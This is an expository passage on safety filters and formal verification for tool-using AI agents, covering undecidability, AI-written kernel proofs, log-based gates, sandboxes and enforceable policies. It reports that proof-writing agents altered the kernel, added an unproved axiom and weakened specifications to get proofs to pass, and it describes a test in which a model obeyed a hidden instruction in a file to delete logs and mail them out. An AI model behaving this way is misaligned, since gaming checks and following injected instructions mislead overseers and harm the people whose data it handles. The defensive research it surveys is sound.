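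Neither argument applies to an algorithm that can read the system's equations. The formula for the car and the wall required no samples. The 1989 theorem also concerns the value function, whereas a filter needs only some safe set and a fallback that works from it. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally claimed that the bound extends to finding a nearly optimal policy. They withdrew their argument for this in *Errata* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 2007), although they still think the claim is probably true. An AI agent that uses a supplier's server is closer to the theorem's setting, because the agent's operators can send requests to the server but can't read the server's code.

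Some families of problems provably avoid the curse of dimensionality. Martin Hutzenthaler, Arnulf Jentzen and colleagues proved that neural networks can represent the solutions of certain heat equations with a number of weights that grows only polynomially with the dimension. Lars Grüne proved a similar result for functions that certify the stability of systems made of weakly interacting parts, and his later work with co-authors covers value functions when the influence of one part on another fades with distance. These results show that a small enough network exists, but not that training will find it or that a verifier could check it.

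### Short descriptions of large systems

If an engineer describes an agent's situation by forty yes-or-no facts, there are 2^40 possible states. The engineer doesn't need to list them, because a page of rules can specify how each action changes each fact. But an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states can be impractically slow relative to the length of the rules.

For example, forty facts can act as the digits of a binary counter. Each step flips the last digit, and any other digit flips when all the digits after it go from 1 to 0. If the system starts at zero and fails when all forty digits are 1, it fails after about 1.1 trillion steps. A simulation running a million steps a second would take almost 13 days to find the failure, and each extra digit would double the time. A person who recognises the counter can give the answer at once. No one has ruled out an algorithm that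 could find such a shortcut in every system with a short description.

Several versions of the reachability problem have no polynomial-time algorithm. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk and colleagues, 2000) proves that computing the best policy for a Markov decision process takes more than polynomial time in the length of the process's description, if that description is compact enough. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra proved in 1979 that deciding who wins certain two-player games with short rules takes exponential time. These games are closer to the filter's problem, in which the controller plays against a disturbance. Unlike the hardness of verifying neural networks, these results do not depend on any unproved conjecture.

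Hidden information makes planning harder even when the description lists every state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared the two cases, and later work added others:

| What the planner knows | Number of steps | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of all states, and which one the system is in | Limited or unlimited | Polynomial in the number of states |
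| A list of all states, but only partial observations | Limited | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, considering only small policies | Limited | Complete for a lower class, still believed intractable |
| Only probabilistic information about the state | Unlimited | Undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. A planner with partial observations has to account for every sequence of observations it might receive, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. The third row comes from *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), which considers only small policies. This restriction matters little for a filter, since a policy too large to store can't be installed.

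The last row comes from *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003). A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly, however long it runs. One problem the paper covers is whether some policy avoids a set of forbidden states with more than a given probability, which is a statistical version of the filter's question. The system may have only a few states, but the planner's beliefs about them are probabilities, which can take infinitely many values.

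A filter that guards against the worst case does not need those probabilities. It can keep a list of the states the system might be in, update the list after each action and observation, and block any action that could lead to failure from one of them. With N states there are at most 2^N such lists, so an algorithm can always decide in principle which actions to block, although a system described by forty yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. *Complexity of Conditional Planning* (Rintanen, 2012) studies plans that keep a system within a desired set of states forever, as a controller inside a controlled invariant set does. It does not measure these plans by expected reward, because that measure leads to undecidability when observations are partial and the number of steps is unlimited.

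### Why agents that run code inherit undecidability

Reachability can also be undecidable in systems without probabilities. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, studied systems that switch between modes, with variables that change continuously in each mode. In one example, the water in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with a valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 with the valve in the other. Their algorithm decides reachability for such systems if the system never compares two variables that follow different laws of motion, and if a variable gets a fresh value whenever its law of motion changes.

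Dropping either condition makes the problem undecidable, even for a system of ordinary clocks plus one stopwatch, which can pause and keep its reading. Mitra, in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, concludes that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of models. No algorithm can handle every model in the class, but many individual models are easy. The water tank breaks the second condition because its level does not jump when the valve turns, yet the time it takes to overflow is easy to calculate.

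Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is undecidable using a two-counter machine, a program that stores two whole numbers of any size and can only add one, subtract one, and test whether a number is zero. For any program, there is a two-counter program that imitates it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. Henzinger and colleagues built an automaton that reaches a certain state exactly when a given two-counter program finishes, so an algorithm for reachability would solve Turing's problem.

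The same construction works for an AI agent that has two text files and a fixed list of instructions. The number of lines in each file serves as a counter. Each instruction is to add a line to one file, remove a line, or jump to another instruction if a file is empty. The last instruction is to delete the customer database. The agent will delete the database if and only if the two-counter program finishes, so no algorithm can tell for every such agent whether the database is safe. An agent that can run code doesn't need the two files, because it can write a script that runs any program and then deletes the database.

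Henry Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "delete". It also assumes unlimited memory and time. With a time limit, one can decide whether a script deletes the database within an hour, for instance by running it for an hour on a copy, provided that nothing outside the copy affects it. Real computers also have finite memory, but this helps little in practice because one gigabyte has 2^(8 billion) possible states.

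The construction also assumes that the filter must check the whole script before it runs. A filter that intercepts the deletion itself can work without determining whether the program will ever attempt it. Operating systems do this with permissions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) reports that when a verified kernel enforced each agent's access to tools, the share of attacks that succeeded on a standard benchmark fell from 48% to 7%. Interception works only if blocking the last step is enough to prevent the harm.

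### Proofs that avoid the undecidable question

A sound analyser may return "don't know", and a filter can treat that result as unsafe, as it can with the undecided cells of a grid. Rice's theorem implies that such an analyser must sometimes return "don't know" for a safe program, but it doesn't limit how rare this can be for the programs people actually write.

The simplest such proof uses an inductive invariant. Suppose an agent cleans up temporary files, and its software lets it delete only files on a list. The list starts empty, and the software adds a file only when the agent creates it. The invariant is that the agent created every file on the list. This is true at the start, and neither creating nor deleting a file can make it false. So the agent never deletes anyone else's file, however long it runs and whatever the language model decides, and proving this doesn't require predicting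 which files it will delete.

Someone has to think of the invariant, though. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, finds one automatically by running a program on sets of values instead of single values. If x lies between 0 and 10, the analyser stores that interval. For y = x − x, it subtracts the interval from itself and computes that y lies between −10 and 10, although y is always 0. This is precise enough to prove that dividing by y + 20 never divides by zero, but dividing by y + 5 raises a false alarm because the interval includes −5. In a loop, the analyser widens the intervals until they stop changing, so it always finishes.

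An interval takes two numbers per variable, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially. In 2003 the analyser Astrée, from the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors such as overflows or divisions by zero. The software has 132,000 lines of code and thousands of variables, and the analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary PC. Intervals alone would have raised too many false alarms, so Astrée's developers examined the alarms and added other kinds of sets, including ellipses to follow the digital filters common in control software. Astrée is therefore precise for this family of programs, but may be far less so for others.

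A proof can even cover every program at once. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching at MIT. One of its theorems is that no user program can corrupt the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. The proof is an induction over the processor's steps. After each step, either the program is still running with access only to its own memory, or the processor has handed control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. In reachability terms, the program is the disturbance. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that sorts programs into harmful and harmless ones, but no such algorithm is needed if the kernel makes every program harmless.

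This guarantee covers only what is stated in the theorem. The verified version of xv6 has a sandbox that prevents a program from opening or deleting files, or stopping other programs. The sandboxed program can still write to the screen, so the theorem doesn't cover what appears there before the computer restarts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that the program could print a fake command prompt, which the user might mistake for the real one.

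### The cost of a verified kernel

For decades the main objection to such proofs was the amount of work they took. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel for security-critical devices. *PROMISE* (2026) credits it with the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, estimated that it took about 20 person-years, compared with about two to write the kernel itself.

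Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents write their proofs, using Anthropic's Claude Code.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C, plus some assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by tools |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 | Two researchers over 102 days |
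| Cost of AI | None | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers |

Two people working for 102 days is less than seven person-months. The comparison is rough, since the seL4 team also had to develop new methods and tools, and the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof covers eight processor cores running at once, power failures at any moment, and the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, whereas the original seL4 proof covers a single core. But the xv6 proof does not show that programs cannot read each other's data, or that the system ever responds. Even so, a factor of twenty or more in human effort is too large for these differences to explain.

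Maintaining the proof also took little time. Any change to the kernel's source code moves instructions around in the compiled program and breaks proofs that mention their addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times, and the agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair the proofs. A certificate for an AI agent's software would need similar repairs whenever a developer changed a tool.

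The researchers still had to do much of the design. They typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. The long ones told the agents which abstractions to use. The agents first tried to prove the file system correct by reasoning about the raw contents of disk blocks, and got stuck. They finished the proof after the researchers made them describe the disk as files and directories.

Other results from 2026 suggest that xv6 was not a lucky case. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a theorem from seL4 to show how language models fail at such proofs, even after several rounds of correction. By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel had given a general coding agent whole theorems to prove, with up to thirty attempts at each (*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, 2026). The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the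 core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and all 217 in a set about the Rust programming language's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems in their test sets, which were mostly easier. In October, *RAIN* (2026) found that general-purpose agents already did so well on one software benchmark that a specialised system's main advantage was its lower cost.

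Kan and colleagues started from theorems that people had already stated and, for Iris itself, already proved. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write new security software, including encryption and network protocols, along with its proofs. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and human supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For most of this software, the proofs show only that it cannot crash from a run-time error. Selected parts have a proof that they compute the right result.

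### Who checks the assumptions

A small program can check a proof, so nobody needs to trust the agent that wrote it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables and four requirements: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". A solver outputs a two-step proof that no values satisfy all four. First, x must be true, because if it were false, the first requirement would make y true and the second would make y false. Second, if x is true, the third requirement makes y true and the fourth makes it false. Each step lists the requirements it uses, so the checker never has to search.

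Finding such a proof may take a long search, and for some problems even the shortest proof is too long to write down. But once someone has a proof, checking it takes time roughly proportional to its length. However, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers that could make them accept false claims, so its agents wrote new checkers and proved them correct.

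A checker confirms that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the engineer wanted. The xv6 project nearly made a serious mistake of this kind. Its agents had proved that the file system survives a crash, but the theorem assumed that the computer restarts with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover the data that was on the disk when the power failed. The agents had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

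Agents can also finish a proof by changing what has to be proved or assumed. One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents could not complete a proof about the file system because the kernel had a bug, so it altered the kernel and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) also reports that agents tend to weaken what has to be proved and add unsound assumptions, and it recommends that human experts own the specification. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent drafted a mathematical development in two hours for $70, compared with about five days for a person. The draft contained wrong assumptions and slightly wrong definitions, and a human spent a day reviewing it.

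Some of this is easy to prevent. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's build system lists every axiom behind the final theorem, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* stops agents from editing a specification after reviewers approve it. Neither measure makes a specification correct, and Philipp points out that a wrong one can still be locked against edits.

A wrong model of the system is harder to notice than an extra axiom. The final xv6 theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions written for the project and 21,000 lines describing the processor. That is far less to read than 1.6 million lines of proof, but reading it doesn't show whether real hardware behaves as described. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a simulated chip and a real circuit board, and found 35 discrepancies with their model. For example, the emulated disk sometimes reordered requests that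 the model's disk carried out in order. The proofs about the disk driver were valid for the model's disk, but the agents had to redo them after the researchers corrected the model.

Making proofs easier to write reduces the work of this kind of correction, but it doesn't reveal that a correction is needed. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the 4,600 lines would have to describe the files, servers and accounts its tools can affect, and state which changes to them count as harm. A proof checker would accept any consistent description, including one that leaves out the backup server.

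## Small finite models of tool-using agents

Baheri and Wei describe a file-handling agent's situation with four yes-or-no predicates: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change it is supposed to make, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. These have only 16 combinations, so a computer can check them all in seconds. Baheri and Wei use a description like this and ordinary logs to build a gate, a safety filter that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls one at a time. The gate comes with a certified limit on the chance of irreversible harm during a task, whichever language model the agent uses.

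### From logs to a gate

The method has five steps:

1. An engineer chooses the predicates, and software evaluates them on the transcript. Their truth values replace the transcript as the state.
2. The engineer sorts all possible tool calls into a short list of action types. A type can include part of a call's arguments, as in "delete a file in production". One type is halting, which hands over to a human.
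3. For each pair of a state and an action type, which Baheri and Wei call a row, the engineer lists the states that could come next. The logs show how often each one did.
4. The algorithm surrounds each row's estimated probabilities with a confidence ball, which contains all the probabilities that are still plausible given the logs.
5. The algorithm computes the worst possible chance of harm and forbids actions until this chance is within a chosen budget.

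The calculation in the last step resembles the recursion for the car and the wall, but V is now the chance of harm, so high values are bad. The controller also changes sides. It chose the best action for the car, but here it counts as an opponent, because the limit has to hold for any model that an operator might install. With k calls left,

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of max over q in C(s,a) of Σ q(s′) V_(k−1)(s′)

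where C(s,a) is the confidence ball for action a in state s, and q(s′) is the probability that s′ comes next. V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after a halt. The first maximum finds the worst choice by the language model, and the second finds the worst environment that is still plausible.

The size of the ball depends on the number of visits n to the row, the number m of outcomes on the engineer's list, the total number of rows R, and the accepted chance δ that any ball misses the truth:

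β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / δ ) )

The radius β limits the sum of the differences between the estimated and the true probabilities.

Suppose a gate has 200 rows and δ is 0.05. One row covers deleting a scratch file and lists two outcomes, in which either the right file or a production file is deleted. The logs contain 1,000 such deletions, all harmless, so the radius is 0.134. Any probability added to one outcome must be taken from the other, so half the radius can move to the harmful outcome, and the gate has to allow for a 6.7% chance of harm per deletion. The recursion raises this to 13% for two deletions and 50% for ten. A gate with a 5% limit on the chance of harm would need about 172,000 harmless deletions in the logs before it could permit ten in one task.

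The formula is very conservative here because it treats rare and common outcomes alike. If the true chance of harm were 0.83%, the probability that 1,000 deletions would all be harmless would be 1 in 4,000, this row's share of δ. A bound based on that calculation would need only about 1,600 harmless deletions.

The engineer must fix n for each row before looking at the logs, and the algorithm uses exactly the first n visits. Otherwise the agent's behavior could bias the estimate. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after its first failure, which would make the number of visits depend on their outcomes. If a row has fewer than n visits, its ball contains every set of probabilities for the listed outcomes. The gate then assumes that an untried action will have its worst listed outcome, so the logs don't need to contain any accidents.

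The algorithm starts by permitting every action in every state, then forbids one action in one state at a time. It prioritizes restrictions that greatly lower the risk and barely affect a competent agent. If nothing else works, it permits only halting.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem says that, with confidence 1 − δ over the logs, the chance of harm within k calls is at most V_k(s) from every state s and for every controller that takes only permitted actions. The controller may use the whole transcript, act at random or actively try to cause harm. There are four assumptions:

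- The predicates are sufficient. Given the current state and action, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next state. This is the Markov property.
- Harm is permanent, so a task that has entered an unsafe state stays there.
- Halting is safe from every state in which harm has not yet occurred.
- Tools respond in the same way whichever model calls them. A person who adapts to the agent would violate this.

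The engineer's lists of outcomes must also be complete. An extra outcome only makes the gate more conservative, but a missing one invalidates the guarantee. The confidence balls don't protect against missing outcomes, because they cover only uncertainty about how likely the listed outcomes are.

The first assumption differs from older uses of predicates in verification. As *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) explains, verifiers normally build the small model so that it conservatively approximates the original system. A proof about the small model then also holds for the original. If the small model fails in a way that the original cannot, the verifier adds detail and tries again. This method requires a description of the original system, which nobody has for an agent's files, servers and accounts.

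### Experiments

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid where they knew the true probabilities. The agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite corner without entering a block of nine cells in the middle, and 16% of its moves slip. A gate built from 12,000 logged runs certified a risk of at most 7.2%, but it had to forbid half of all state-action pairs to do so. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%. When they repeated the test with 100 independently drawn sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified one.

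The second test was closer to real use. The agent's task is to get confirmation and then change a production file. Each time it reads a file, it has a 50% chance of getting confirmation. It can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt, and 12% of calls misfire. The 16 states and six action types form 96 state-action pairs. The agent can cause harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either.

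Baheri and Wei built five gates from these logs. A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks behind each of them, but they differed greatly in safety:

| How the gate treats the logs | Certified risk | Risk from a hostile controller | Share of the 96 pairs forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence balls (Baheri and Wei) | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
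| Takes the observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The gate that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave every unseen event a probability of zero. It therefore certified zero risk, and a hostile controller caused harm in all 200 repetitions.

The estimated probabilities probably contributed little to the confidence-ball gate's own figure of zero. Even with 4,000 visits per row, its balls leave a chance of about 3% for any listed outcome, so a permitted call that could lead directly to harm would have raised the certified risk. The four forbidden pairs must therefore block the listed routes to harm. An engineer could probably have found these pairs from the lists, without any logs.

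Baheri and Wei then tested seven controllers with and without this gate: the scripted agent, and three small language models from the Qwen2.5 family at two randomness settings each. Each controller ran 150 tasks. In 39 of these, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the gate, the share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With the gate, none of the 1,050 tasks had an unsafe outcome, which puts each controller's rate of unsafe outcomes below 2% with 95% confidence.

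The gate did not make the agents less useful. Without it, the largest model carried out the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacks. The gate blocked every attempt the model made to delete the logs, and the model still completed 55.3% of its tasks. The middle-sized model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the gate and 3.3% without it. This model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation, and when the gate blocked the change, it went back and got the confirmation.

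However, these models only had to pick one of six tool names. The test left out the free-text arguments of real calls, which give an agent so many possible actions. The theorem also covers much stronger models, but only if the action types distinguish every argument that matters for safety. A capable agent that writes its own arguments is more likely to find one that the types don't distinguish, such as a write to a harmless-looking file that another program reads as instructions.

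### Testing the predicates

Logs can be used to detect a missing predicate. If the predicates are sufficient, then given the current state and action, the next state should not depend on the previous state. Baheri and Wei tested this row by row. With all four predicates, none of the 15 rows with enough data showed this dependence, but without the confirmation predicate, 4 of 7 rows did.

The test gives no information about rows that the agent rarely visits, and it can miss a dependence on events several calls earlier. It can therefore "refute a predicate set, never certify one", as Baheri and Wei write.

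They also prove that if the rest of the transcript can change the next-state probabilities by up to η, measured in the same way as the radius, the bound for a task of T calls rises by at most Tη/2. For ten calls, an η of 0.01 would use up a 5% budget. The largest difference measured in the file-system test was 0.08, which chance alone could easily produce in a sample of that size. But a true η of 0.08 could add 40 percentage points to the bound, so the test is far too weak to rule out a dependence on the transcript large enough to matter.

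### What each extra predicate costs

Each new predicate doubles the number of states, and therefore the number of rows that the logs have to cover. The table assumes ten action types, two possible outcomes per row, 1,000 visits per row and δ = 0.05:

| Predicates | States | Rows | Radius | Logged calls needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 160 | 0.13 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 0.16 | 10 million |
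| 20 | 1.05 million | 10.5 million | 0.20 | 10.5 billion |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 11 trillion | 0.26 | 11 quadrillion |

The radius grows slowly because the number of rows appears inside a logarithm. The curse of dimensionality still applies to the data, since the number of logged calls needed grows exponentially with the number of predicates. If an operator's agents complete a million tasks a day with ten calls each, collecting the logs for twenty predicates would take almost three years, even if every row came up equally often. Rare combinations would take far longer.

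Short lists of outcomes are also essential. If the engineer allowed any of the million states to follow any action, the radius after 1,000 visits would be about 38, which would rule out nothing because two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2. Reducing the radius to 0.20 would take about 36 million visits per row.

Longer tasks make the bound looser. Baheri and Wei prove that it exceeds the true worst-case risk by at most T times the largest radius, but with ten calls and a radius of 0.13, that limit is already more than 1. In practice the bound can be much tighter. On the grid, the limit on the gap was more than 2, but the actual gap was 0.06.

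Real agents may need far fewer logs than the figures in the table. No logs are needed for combinations that cannot occur, actions that the gate forbids anyway, or calls with only one possible outcome. If each action depends on only three of the twenty predicates and changes no others, engineers could also pool an action's logs from all states that agree on those three into one estimate. That would leave 80 estimates instead of 10 million, and 80,000 visits would be enough. Baheri and Wei's method would need an extension to do this, because it estimates each row separately. The recursion itself is easy to run for a million states, but not for the trillion that forty predicates produce.

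Pooling logs in this way requires an engineer to know which facts affect which actions. If the predicates leave out whether a backup exists, the logs will mix reversible and irreversible deletions, and the resulting average may be wrong for both. Collecting more logs won't fix this if they don't record whether a backup exists either.

### Other probabilistic models of agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the chance of reaching given states in a finite random model. The paper tests the method on a simulated household agent run by GPT-4o-mini. One example rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. From 30 recorded runs of each task, ProbGuard estimates how often the agent moves from one combination of predicates (true-or-false conditions) to another. During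 a new run, it computes the chance that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

Without ProbGuard, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. When ProbGuard halted the agent as soon as the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90%, 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but only 10.4% completed the task. When it instead added a warning to the model's prompt, 14.1% were unsafe and 47.7% completed the task.

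ProbGuard's test results come without a guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that certifying the predicted probabilities to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs per task in this setting. Even then, the guarantee would not cover errors from badly chosen predicates. ProbGuard's model also combines the agent's behavior and the environment's responses, so its estimates go out of date when an operator installs a new language model and the agent's behavior changes.

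*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) separates the agent's choices from their effects, as Baheri and Wei do, but developers still have to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns predicates from logs, using a decision tree that selects the facts that best predict the agent's next tool call. This criterion can miss facts that matter for safety. If an agent never checks for backups, it behaves the same way whether or not one exists, so the existence of a backup does not help predict its next call. The prototype also treats transitions that are absent from the logs as impossible. This is useful for detecting unusual behaviour, but the same assumption led one of the five gates to certify zero risk and fail.

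There is still little research on probabilistic safety guarantees for agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to bound the risk when predicates come from classifiers that make mistakes.

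### Restricting what the agent can do

A gate needs no data about actions the agent cannot take. If an administrator removes an agent's access to production, all the rows about production disappear, and several predicates may disappear too. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the access its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents typically have access to all their tools all the time. The access a language model needs is hard to predict because the model can behave like many different programs.

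Listing the permitted tools is often too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can send money to anyone once a payment tool is on the list. ToolFence therefore derives limits on the arguments from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted content. *Progent* (2025) also uses rules about tool names and arguments. A language model can propose changes to these rules, but a solver checks whether each change narrows or widens the agent's privileges, and any widening needs approval. A hidden instruction therefore can't widen the privileges unnoticed, although it may still make the agent misuse a permitted call. Such rules are hard to apply to agents that operate a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor.

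A sandbox confines an agent to an isolated environment, such as a copy of a few folders. This protects everything outside, but not the work inside, which may also be valuable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleanup command that deletes many files without leaving the folder where the agent is allowed to work.

### Making actions reversible

Cordon delays an agent's effects until the end of a task. It writes file changes to a shadow copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole, and either carries out the pending effects or discards them. In tests on 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed both the workflows and the stand-ins, so these results are weak evidence of how much better Cordon would do in practice.

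In rollback tests, Cordon restored the files after a failed step, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. Git's restore command typically left 73 differences, because it doesn't undo changes to files that Git isn't tracking. *DeltaBox* (2026) also restores the memory of running programs, which can otherwise no longer match the restored files.

A sandbox can undo local changes with fairly little slowdown. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a slowdown of 14.5% for a sandbox that can roll back its file system. Undoing calls to external services is harder, because the sandbox needs a reverse operation for every call it permits. If an agent has rented a cloud server, for example, the sandbox has to send the provider a request to shut the server down.

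*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on how they can be undone. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if a later step fails. It holds back the confirmation e-mail until the whole booking has succeeded, because an e-mail can't be unsent. In one test it released all 500 valid e-mails and none of the 500 invalid ones. The guarantee holds only if every call with an effect passes through Atomix, developers have classified each action correctly, and the software coordinating the agents correctly reports when earlier work has finished.

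Cancelling a reservation may not restore the original situation, since the hotel may charge a fee or may have turned away another guest in the meantime. Engineers call this kind of repair "compensation". According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), an earlier system called SagaLLM uses a language model to identify the operation that compensates for each tool call, and the model may get it wrong.

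Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that an agent may edit files, update a database and call a web service in one task, and that nobody has studied how to coordinate undoing these changes. If several agents share these systems, undoing one agent's work must leave the others' work intact.

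Reversible execution makes some of Baheri and Wei's assumptions easier to satisfy. In the earlier example, an agent scheduled a mass mailing for midnight and had no permission to cancel it, so halting came too late. If the mailing waits in an outbox, halting stops it. Risk also no longer builds up from call to call, as it did with the ten deletions, because no call causes permanent harm until the system releases the pending effects. The gate then makes one decision and can examine all the effects together. Some checks are simple, such as Cordon's limit on how many files a task may delete, but checking whether a waiting e-mail is truthful is much harder.

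## Rules that depend on the meaning of an action

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that sends e-mails and makes payments for a user under three rules:

- It never pays any one recipient more than a fixed total per day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.
- It never e-mails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

A gate can check the daily total exactly by keeping a running sum for each recipient and day, the revocation rule with a yes-or-no flag, and the approved list with a simple lookup. But whether an e-mail contains personal data depends on what the words mean. A search for credit card numbers would miss "the man in flat 4 is back from rehab". For this rule the gate needs a judge, usually a language model that scores how likely an action is to break the rule, and judges make mistakes.

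### What a gate can enforce

Even a gate with a perfect judge can't enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what has happened so far, so it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it. "Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property, and to enforce it the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. "Every user eventually gets access to the printer" isn't a safety property, because no matter how long a user has waited, they may still get access later.

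A monitor also can't exactly enforce a rule that a program must leak nothing about a secret. Whether a message reveals the secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

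Ray adapts the theory to gates for AI agents. These gates have to decide about each action before it takes effect, since nobody can recall a payment or an e-mail afterwards. A gate must prevent every unacceptable history without blocking or changing any action in an acceptable one. Ray proves that a gate can do this exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's program can recognise which histories are still acceptable. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any yes-or-no questions it relies on, such as whether an e-mail contains personal data.

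If every violation of a policy becomes final at some step, the gate can enforce the policy by refusing any action that would make the history unacceptable. But if some violation never becomes final, the history could still turn out to be acceptable at every step, so the gate has to allow each action and ends up allowing the whole violation.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails in this way. If the gate refuses a payment the agent proposes, it may block an acceptable history in which the payment would have been confirmed. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, it can't take the money back. A deadline would determine when the rule is violated, but the gate can't keep the deadline from passing or make anyone send a confirmation.

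*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies more powerful monitors that can also hold back actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, much as Cordon's outbox holds messages until the end of a task. This works if the user confirms the payment, but not if the confirmation is the recipient's receipt.

A gate that can only refuse actions also can't make an agent take a required one. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) addresses this problem in a car's voice assistant. One policy is that turning on the air conditioning must also close any window that is more than 20% open. If the four windows are at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the software works out that the first two must close and passes the language model an instruction to close each one.

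Ray's theory assumes that refusing is harmless, much as Baheri and Wei assume halting is, so the midnight mailing has to count as sent as soon as the agent schedules it.

### Which rule sets software can analyse

An operator might want to know in advance whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero. The proof uses the same two-counter programs that make reachability undecidable. The gate can still enforce such rules, because it only has to update the counters after each action.

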